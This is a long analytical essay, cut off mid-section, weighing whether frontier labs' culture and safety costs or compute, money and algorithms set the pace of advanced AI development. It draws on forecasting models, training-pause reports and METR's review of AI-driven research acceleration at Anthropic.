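# Do Lab Culture and the Cost of Safety Measures Set the Pace of AI Development?

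## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Forecasters who try to predict when more advanced AI will arrive mostly start from these companies' computing power (compute for short, meaning chips, data centres and electricity), the money that buys it, and improvements in method that get more capability out of it. A rival view holds that the timing depends mainly on what a lab's culture favours, how worried its researchers are, and what its safety measures cost. Culture here means the shared beliefs, habits and decision rules that govern what a lab bets on, how fast it works and what it refuses to do.

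As stated, the view is too vague to be right or wrong. "The date" of an AI system could mean any of four dates, and "mainly" has at least three meanings. The same facts can lead to opposite answers depending on which meaning of "mainly" is used.

### From a planned model to a released one

Each safety decision affects a particular point in the development of a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean the training data. They then pretrain the model, which learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet a product.

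Pretraining runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and judges that runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile. The usual reasoning is that a lab that starts later has better chips and methods, and can overtake a rival whose earlier run is still going.

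After pretraining, developers refine the base model by training it further on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers alternate between this training and testing until the model meets their specification. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from this stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A lab that suspends RL therefore suspends one of the main sources of new capability.

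Next, employees start using the model, often to write code and run experiments for its successor. The 2026 update of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that appear to have gone through such a period, and notes that a developer may keep a model internal permanently. Outsiders get access only after this internal use, if at all.

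OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides work on a model into three phases (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before the model moves from one to the next. The company acknowledges that its requirements slow its releases.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a modelling paper on how fast AI development should go, treats a lab as dividing a stock of compute among work that advances the frontier, safety work, and service to customers. Chips used for one are not available for the others.

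### What a timeline forecasts

A timeline is a forecast of the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability, and the date depends heavily on the level chosen. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a series of milestones that other researchers have borrowed. One is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. A later one is an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives the group's estimate that getting from the first to the second would take a year and a half at full speed.

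*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which builds on the same scenario, defines "at full speed" as the lab putting half of its compute into capability research, the work meant to make models more capable, and 5 percent into safety. People choose those percentages, and nothing in physics or economics fixes them. So even a forecast built on chips and money includes a management decision, and forecasters ordinarily hold that decision constant as the number of chips grows. People who think culture sets the dates object to that practice.

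### Four dates that a safety decision can move

The earliest of the four dates is when a system becomes technically feasible, meaning that some lab could build it with existing chips and methods if it tried. Nobody observes this date, because a finished system shows only that feasibility came earlier. A cautious lab can delay it indirectly by running fewer experiments, which slows the discovery of methods, but much of what determines the date continues whatever that lab does. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that installed compute keeps growing even if a lab pauses, so that the lab returns to more chips than it left. A bold lab can also bring the date forward. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company which is ahead accelerates the field.

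The date of first training is when a lab makes the system. There are now clear cases of labs delaying it, or at least delaying steps toward it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported a two-week halt to RL on models that OpenAI meant to deploy, with the company's largest planned RL run on hold for longer. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Six weeks is about a sixth of the nine-month ceiling on useful run length, which is noticeable but well within the range of ordinary engineering delays.

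The release date is the one most people hear about and the easiest to move. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites this as an example of a company keeping a development to itself. Not all of that time went to safety, since "iteration" also covers ordinary polishing. In 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, to add safety testing after concluding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's own rules (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

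Wide use comes last, and a lab can hold it back even after launch. OpenAI gave Astra first to a limited set of organisations and planned to restrict its strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of trusted testers. But factors outside the lab also strongly affect this stage. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists 68 delays and non-releases in those markets and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. The main barrier was data protection law, which has little to do with fear of advanced AI.

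These dates can be months apart, and the difference is critical to the question of when advanced AI arrives. A lab that finishes a model in March and releases it in September has delayed public access by six months without delaying its own work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as upstream of public release, because companies can use their most capable systems to accelerate the research behind later ones. If the chips that would have served customers go to research instead, a late release could even bring the next training date forward.

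Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a wide gap between internal and public models makes it more likely that capabilities will advance faster than society can understand and react to them.

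The labs make this distinction in their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the non-profit METR, which tests frontier models, lists commitments to halt deployment separately from commitments to halt development. A long record of late releases is therefore weak evidence about when advanced AI will first exist, while late or cancelled training would be much stronger evidence.

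### Three strengths of the claim

The weak form of the claim is that lab culture and the cost of safety measures can speed up or delay AI development. One good case is enough to establish this, and OpenAI has provided several. In August 2026 the company said publicly that tighter security had brought significant costs and delays to its frontier research, as Help Net Security reported. In November it described holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These are OpenAI's own accounts, and a lab has reasons to attribute a late product to caution. Still, publicly halting training sets a lab back, which makes it a poor choice for a lab that only wants to look careful. The weak claim is true and hardly anyone disputes it, but it leaves open whether the delays last weeks or years.

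A middle version of the claim is that culture and the cost of safety measures explain most of the differences between labs in who reaches a given capability first, and by how much. The usual argument for it, which is more common in online debate than in research papers, starts from Google. If compute alone decided the order, Google should always have been ahead of OpenAI. It was not, so something about the two organisations must have mattered. The standard reply is that hardware keeps getting cheaper. A training run that takes up a dauntingly large share of a lab's chips today will be routine in a few years, so the bolder lab gains a lead and the cautious one reaches the same capability later. Both can be right, because the argument from Google is about which lab gets there first, while the reply is about whether any lab gets there at all.

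Testing the middle version properly would require comparing labs with similar compute and money but different cultures, to see whether culture predicted the gap between them. There are only a handful of frontier labs, which is a poor sample. Hindsight also biases descriptions of culture, because people call a lab bold after it has shipped first. Such descriptions are useful evidence only if somebody wrote them down before the result came in.

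The strong claim is that culture and the cost of safety measures matter more than compute and investment in determining when advanced AI arrives. No prominent researcher or lab head seems to defend this claim in full. Amodei comes close when he writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", but he is describing how dangerous AI will be, not when it will arrive. He is more restrained about timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) attributes the recent acceleration primarily to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and says that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two".

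Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that competent work and moderate caution will keep the risks small. He also holds that Anthropic's racing induces other companies to race. If so, one lab's strategy affects every lab's timeline, which is part of the strong claim, though most of the discussion is about slowing development down rather than speeding it up.

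The strong claim thus combines arguments from three groups of people. One argues that bold organisations make advances first, another that worried researchers slow development, and a third that safety work takes compute and time from everything else. Each argument could be correct even if the combined claim is false, and someone who accepts one need not accept the others.

### Three meanings of "mainly"

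The claim that compute, and not culture, mainly sets the pace could mean that compute accounts for most of the progress so far. Epoch AI makes this type of claim when it attributes about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018 to longer training times. The method is to divide the total growth among the factors that grew and see which has the largest share.

They could mean instead that the arrival date is most sensitive to compute. To test this, one would move each factor from its lowest to its highest plausible value and measure how far the date shifts. This test doesn't use past growth.

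The bookkeeping can give a factor no credit at all while the date remains very sensitive to it. A formula from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) makes this easy to see. In that paper the pace of progress is proportional to

$$(xK)^{\varepsilon}\,\phi(F)$$

where *K* is the lab's compute, *x* is its research share (the fraction of compute that goes to capability research), and *φ(F)* is how productive the current model, of capability *F*, is as a research tool. The exponent *ε* measures how strongly the pace responds to compute. With *ε* at one half, a lab that halves its research share drops to 1/√2 of its former pace, or about 71 percent, not to 50.

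If a lab's compute doubled every six months for four years while its research share stayed at one half, its compute would grow 256-fold and the first part of the formula 16-fold. All of that growth would be due to compute, because the research share never changed. Someone accounting for the growth this way would conclude that management's choice of share was irrelevant.

But suppose the same lab is now 18 months from a milestone, and management permanently halves the share. If research is measured in units such that a full-speed lab completes 2^(t/12) − 1 of them by month *t*, the milestone takes 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83 units. At 71 percent of the pace, the lab needs 22 months to do that much. If the share instead stays the same and compute doubles every twelve months rather than every six, the milestone arrives after 22.5 months. Halving the share therefore delays the milestone nearly as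 much as halving compute growth, even though compute growth explained all of the past and the share explained none of it.

| Change from today on | Milestone 18 months away | Milestone five years away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 60 months |
| Research share halved | 22 months | 66 months |
| Compute growth halved | 22.5 months | 97 months |

The last column extends the arithmetic well past the 18 months the paper's formula was built for, so it is an illustration, not a forecast, but it does show how much the time horizon matters. A lab that halves its research share regains its old amount of research compute after one more doubling, which takes six months, so the cut can never delay it by more than six months. The delay from slower compute growth keeps increasing the longer the slowdown lasts. Choices inside the lab can therefore matter about as much as the supply of chips over a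 short period, but chip supply matters more over a long one unless the choice is much more drastic than a halving. Cutting the research share to a tenth of its old level would stretch the 18 months to 33, and cutting it to zero would keep the lab from reaching the milestone for as long as the cut lasted.

Here too, changing the research share can delay the 18-month milestone far more than it can bring it forward. A lab that starts at 50 percent can at most double its share, which brings the milestone forward by less than four months, but it can cut the share as far as management likes. Culture may speed up progress more in other ways, such as through an early bet on a method that turns out to work, but the formula doesn't include those.

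In this second sense of "mainly", the claim depends on what counts as "plausible". A lab's choices matter a great deal if it could really cut its research share to a tenth, but very little if competitors, customers and investors would never let it go below 40 percent. Two people who agree on every number in the formula can still disagree about the claim if they differ on whether labs are free to slow down.

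The remaining sense of "mainly" concerns which factor causes the other, culture or compute. One argument is that culture comes first. Before a lab had a hundred thousand chips, someone had to believe that a model of that size was worth building and persuade others to pay for it, so the growth curves that forecasters extrapolate are themselves products of a culture. The opposing argument is that once chips were cheap enough and many people could see the payoff at the same time, a bold culture was bound to emerge somewhere to pursue it.

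Evidence on this would have to be historical. It would need to show whether the lab's conviction came before or after the funding, and how long another lab would have taken to make the same bet if the first had declined. The second question matters more, because a decision can lead to everything that follows and still change the date very little. If a rival would have done the same thing a year later, the decision sped up development by at most a year.

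## How computing power, money and algorithms drive progress

One account explains the timing of AI progress by computing power, money and algorithms, without reference to anyone's character. A model trained with more computing power is more capable, and the relation is regular enough that a lab can estimate the gain before it pays for the training run. A better training method has the same effect as more chips. Investors pay for the chips as long as they expect to earn the money back. If this account is right, one lab's hesitation mostly changes which lab trains the next model first.

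Forecasters focus on inputs such as chips and electricity partly because they can look up chip deliveries and power contracts, while no one regularly publishes a measure of how bold a lab is. That makes the inputs easier to use in forecasts, but it doesn't show that they affect progress more than boldness does.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Frontier labs have increased the compute in their training runs about fivefold each year, and in 2025 Epoch AI thought they might continue at this rate for another year or two. Their total stock of chips grows more slowly. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, a factor of 2.2.

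Labs can close the gap between those two rates by moving chips into training from other uses, but not for long. If the stock of chips grew 2.2-fold a year and training compute grew fivefold, the share of chips used for training would more than double annually. A lab that began with a tenth of its chips in training would need more than all of them by the end of the third year. Cheaper chips would extend that period somewhat, because the 2.2-fold figure is measured in dollars. Managers decide how to reallocate chips, so some of the growth that forecasters record as "compute" already comes from choices inside the lab.

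Revenue has grown faster than OpenAI's spending did. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the first months of 2026. This matters for the supply of chips because a lab with customers can already show investors a return.

Progress in methods is harder to measure. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that better methods reduce the training compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.5 each year.

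| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | about 5x | mid-2020s |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 2.2x | mid-2024 to mid-2025 |
| Revenue of frontier companies | 3.2x, 4.7x, 8x (annualised) | 2024, 2025, early 2026 |
| Efficiency of training methods | about 3.5x | 2019 to 2025 |

### Dividing the credit

Researchers combine chips and methods into one quantity called effective compute, which is the compute a lab used multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If a lab has four times as many chips and its methods are 3.5 times as efficient, it has 14 times the effective compute. Because the two factors multiply, researchers calculate each one's share of the increase from its logarithm, since logarithms add. In this example, chips account for 53 percent of the increase and methods for 47 percent.

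The 3.5 figure, though, is inferred rather than measured directly. Whitfill and colleagues start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. They separately estimate that ten times the effective compute lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold, which implies that effective compute grew about 14-fold a year. Growth in training compute accounts for roughly a factor of four, and they attribute the remaining factor of 3.5 to better methods.

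Progress in methods is estimated as what remains after accounting for other factors, so errors in measuring those factors affect the estimate. The 95 percent interval for annual progress in methods runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. If compute grew fourfold a year, methods account for a third of overall progress at the low end and nearly three quarters at the high end. The claim that compute explains most of the progress so far therefore depends on which estimate within that range one chooses.

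The remainder also includes every contribution other than chips, such as a new architecture, cleaner data, a better engineer, or a research group that gives up quickly on experiments that don't work. If culture makes a lab more inventive, growth accounting counts the result as algorithmic progress. Because this method doesn't measure culture separately, it can't show that culture contributed nothing.

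For several years the standard estimate of how fast algorithms improve came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024). They fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. They also concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to performance gains over the period than better methods had.

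In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that earlier work implied between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with individual innovations removed and found that these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Based on other research, they estimated that further innovations contributed less than another tenfold. Together these explain a gain of less than 100-fold, which leaves most of the implied gain unexplained.

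Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the efficiency gain from better algorithms depends on scale. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, beats older recurrent networks by a margin that widens as compute grows. Allowing for this, they could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers. They also found that small models had improved far less than people thought.

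Suppose a method doubles efficiency at one scale and improves it 20-fold at a scale a thousand times larger. A lab adopts the method while it is small and then buys a thousand times the chips. Its measured efficiency rises tenfold during the expansion without any new invention. An accounting of progress would credit this gain to algorithms, but it would not have appeared without the chips. This supports the explanation based on inputs, because part of the progress in methods depends on compute. It also means that choosing the right method early benefits a lab more if the lab later becomes large.

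### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues built their model to test how sensitive the dates are to compute. It has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* times *A*, the efficiency of methods. Efficiency improves as the lab spends compute *E* on experiments. The exponent *λ* sets how much experiments help, and *β* sets how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as methods improve.

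*A* can grow at a steady rate only if experiments grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. *A* then grows at *λ/β* times the rate of *E*. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total compute, the growth rate of every term on the right is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

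In this model, methods improve only through compute, because they come from experiments and experiments require chips. It is the purest version of the account based on inputs, and it fits OpenAI's record reasonably well. Under the three researchers' estimates, the horizon should grow at nearly 90 percent of the rate of compute, and on a logarithmic chart of OpenAI's history the lines for horizon and compute have almost the same slope.

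The researchers tested one part of the model on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods are the same and only the compute differs, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. They gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. A single slope then explained 91 percent of the remaining variation, or 95 percent after they corrected for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. The line flattens slightly at the highest levels of compute. The researchers don't treat the result as decisive, because they tested only two families and Qwen's horizons were inferred from benchmark scores.

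The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Under these projections, an AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implied. If it must succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slow period. If the flattening at the top of the trend line is real, even the milestone for week-long tasks is delayed by seven years instead of two.

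These delays are much longer than any a lab has so far imposed on itself. Four years is about 35 times the six weeks by which Anthropic reportedly delayed its next pretraining run. On the sensitivity test, there is a strong case that compute sets the pace of AI development, provided the model holds outside the years it was fitted to.

The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues depends on the assumption that compute, not research labour, limits the discovery of new methods. Adding human staff barely changes the result, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent. But AI systems that do research could increase the labour far faster than hiring does. The model excludes that case, and the researchers say their forecast applies only if it doesn't happen.

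The other doubt concerns the steady trend they started from. By early 2026, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, according to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*. On a log scale that is nearly twice the earlier rate, so the model would require the growth rate of compute to have nearly doubled too. The post instead attributes the faster growth to labs expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of the budget.

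Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the idea that a new kind of training raised the pace. The institute fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Labs still needed a great deal of compute to exploit the new training method.

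### Why the build-up of chips may slow

OpenAI's projections are one company's plans, but Epoch AI gives a more general reason to expect slower growth: bigger projects take longer. A small lab can rent chips within days, while a large one has to put up buildings and power plants. Projects beyond a certain size also require new chip factories.

| What the lab needs | Rough investment | Lead time |
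|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Chips of its own | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| An upgraded chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold increase in computing power all at once, because betting on an untested promise could lose them hundreds of billions of dollars. Instead, they fund perhaps a tenfold increase, wait for the resulting products to show a return, and then decide again. Each wait is longer than the last. At OpenAI's past growth rate, a trillion-dollar stock of chips would arrive around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it to about 2035.

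The size of the effect is uncertain. The essay estimates the extra lead time at about a year for every tenfold increase in compute, but later refers to eight months and accepts four months as plausible. Investors may also learn about returns sooner than Epoch AI supposed. If Todd's figure holds up and revenue is growing eightfold a year, they can learn a good deal from it before the next data centre is finished, though this does less to shorten the time needed to build a chip factory.

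Companies can also shorten lead times. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. The supply of chips therefore depends partly on how fast a company is willing to build. Growth in spending depends on investors' beliefs about AI, which are mostly about profit. Epoch AI doesn't cite fear of dangerous AI as a cause of the slowdown.

### What researchers say about the inputs

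Another approach is to ask researchers. Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts what might contribute most to machines that match human abilities, and certain algorithmic approaches came first, followed by computing power and then data. In a survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), most respondents thought that unlimited compute would speed up progress by at least 50 percent. That gain is sizable but modest for unlimited compute, which suggests that these experts expected other factors to soon limit progress.

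In its surveys, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asks how past progress would have changed with less of each of these inputs: researchers, data, compute, funding and better algorithms. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) went to authors who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences.

That list doesn't include caution or culture. The closest item is researcher effort, which covers how much work people do but not how boldly they do it or what they decline to build. The answers could therefore show how the inputs compare with one another, but not whether any of them matters more than a lab's choices.

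There is also little reason to think that researchers judge such questions precisely. In the 2022 survey, respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, but a year later the date was 2047. If researchers' forecasts can shift that much in a year, their estimates of how the past decade would have gone with half the chips may be no more reliable.

### What forecasting models assume about speed

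The best-known forecasting models have a similar gap. In a 2020 report on biological anchors for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, based on several comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much, given the price of hardware, the efficiency of algorithms and developers' willingness to spend.

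Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has the same structure but uses a different estimate of the compute required. It combines that estimate with progress in algorithms, investment in training, and the availability and cost of compute. In both models, willingness to spend is the only attitude that can change the predicted date. Neither model accounts for a lab that has the money and chips but chooses to wait.

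Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff speeds adds feedback. In the model, software and hardware progress faster as AI takes over more of the research, and people invest even more once AI's economic value becomes obvious.

Epoch AI's GATE model, which links AI development to economic growth, calculates that the optimal investment in AI today would be $25 trillion, a figure Epoch AI itself calls dubious. Actual investment is a small fraction of that, because investors doubt the returns and data centres take years to build, a delay that GATE hardly represents. Models that assume everyone moves as fast as the payoff justifies can therefore mislead, since they leave out hesitation, which can have a large effect even when it has nothing to do with safety.

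The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts explicitly assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is a sensible assumption for showing governments how little time they might have. But it excludes any slowing caused by lab culture or the cost of safety measures, so the forecasts can't count as evidence that these effects are small. The forecasts also wouldn't be wrong if the milestones arrived late because labs had slowed down.

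A lab's willingness to go fast could be added to these models as an effect on how much the lab spends, what fraction of its compute goes to capability research, or how much progress it gets from each experiment. Safety policies are designed to change only the second of these, which is the research share from the formula discussed earlier.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Until late 2026, nearly all of this evidence came from outside the labs or from the labs' own statements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed outside review of how fast a frontier lab is moving and why. METR's researchers worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that their effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working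 full time. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access to information. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what it received, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which left out particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data.

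METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's number is higher because it includes new models that the company hasn't released. The Indian Express describes three such models, which finished training between July and October.

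Outsiders who track only released models would therefore have missed part of the speed-up.

The estimate depends on how the analysis is done. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, and the low end is close to no acceleration. Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow, as Infobae notes, and benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team, though the team settled on a doubling.

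#### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but labels this estimate very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI assistance would account for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

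Researchers at Anthropic mostly use the company's models as assistants, which don't yet make major contributions on their own to the most important parts of training. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, users of the best internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run, so the company speeds up by much less.

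Thomas Kwa made a more careful argument for a large effect on individuals in a July 2026 note for METR. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make the company's researchers more than twice as productive. But he estimated researchers' productivity, not the rate at which models improve.

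METR saw no sign of a shortage of algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the review. The finding is compatible with the forecasts of slower compute growth, since most of the slowdown they predict comes after those 12 months.

#### What Anthropic removed

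METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and whether its conclusions depended on the removed material, which they do. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports him as saying that the omitted details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say by how much.

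On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In it, METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. KSL reported METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report had, overall, understated the acceleration. By contradicting its host on this point, METR showed that it was at least not simply repeating what it was told.

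#### What the finding means for the dispute

Compute alone doesn't easily explain this result. If capability grew in proportion to compute, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a lab could double its pace only by doubling the growth rate of its compute. Anthropic seems to have come close to doubling its pace without faster growth in training compute. AI appears to have begun supplying research labour, a case the three researchers had excluded.

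Compute is still part of the explanation, though. METR's statement concerns training compute, and the supply of chips that run experiments and AI assistants may have grown faster. Past compute and methods also made the assistants good enough to be useful, through earlier training runs. The wider account based on inputs therefore still holds if it treats AI labour as an input that other inputs produce.

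The result gives little support to a cultural explanation. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so culture could explain the change in speed only if the company's habits had changed to match around October 2025. The public evidence shows better tools instead. McCandlish's worry about a road map also suggests that technique mattered more than culture, because rivals can copy a technique much more easily than a culture. Anthropic's staff may have adopted these tools more eagerly than others would have, but testing that would require a comparison with a lab that had equally good models and used them less.

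The chief executive called for a slower pace on 12 September, in the middle of METR's visit. The data already included most of the acceleration by then, and seven weeks is too short a time to show whether his appeal had any effect inside his own company. The episode does show that a lab whose leaders publicly worry about speed can still have doubled its own over the previous year.

The finding also means that one kind of caution, barring researchers from using their own company's models, would slow development more now than a few years ago, when it would have had almost no effect. If METR's central guesses are right, such a ban at Anthropic would cut the company's pace from 2 to about 1.2, a loss of 40 percent, even if it kept all its training chips.

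## How a lab's culture changes its speed

Comparing labs with each other tests the role of culture better than METR's comparison of Anthropic with its own past. Culture could affect a lab's pace through which approaches it commits to, how quickly it turns ideas into trained models, and what it is willing to release. The best-documented comparison is between Google and OpenAI. Google had far more chips and had invented the most important method, but OpenAI first used that method at very large scale.

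### The bet on scale

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It was 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, and had nearly the same design. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text from the internet, but it could also translate, do simple arithmetic and solve word analogies after seeing a few examples.

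In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020) asked why no lab other than OpenAI had built GPT-3. Lack of money was a poor explanation, since he put the cost of training at about $5 million. He estimated that training took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that Google's London lab DeepMind built in 2017. Google researchers had also invented the transformer architecture that GPT-3 uses.

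Gwern thought the other labs didn't believe that scaling up a simple model would work. The strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can make it larger and train it on more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI believed this. DeepMind, as Gwern read it, held a weaker version. It believed that each component of intelligence can be scaled up, but that researchers must first invent the components one by one, roughly like the modules of a brain. A lab that believes this uses its compute to search for the right algorithms and has little reason to spend millions on one simple model. Google's other AI lab, Google Brain, seemed to him too focused on things it could soon put into products such as Google Translate.

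Gwern inferred what people believed from their publications and their comments on Twitter. Google co-founder Brin (2025) has since confirmed part of it. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, he told a Stanford audience that the company "for sure messed up" after it published the transformer paper, because it didn't take the result seriously enough and didn't invest in scaling up the compute. Brin was in a position to know, and the admission reflects badly on his own company, but he made it eight years later, when it was clear that scaling had worked.

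The labs differed in their incentives as well as their convictions. OpenAI had little to lose. Gwern points out that it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, which required a large staff and Google's long-term funding, so its best chance was a risky bet on a neglected idea. DeepMind had a secure budget and no reason to take such a risk. If the researchers had swapped employers, their beliefs might well have changed to suit their new incentives.

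A rough calculation shows how much time such a bet can gain. Suppose better methods make a given model 3.5 times cheaper to train each year, the rate that Whitfill and colleagues estimate, and each lab builds the model once the cost falls to what it is willing to spend. A lab willing to spend *k* times as much as its rivals then gets there earlier by

$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln 3.5}\ \text{years}$$

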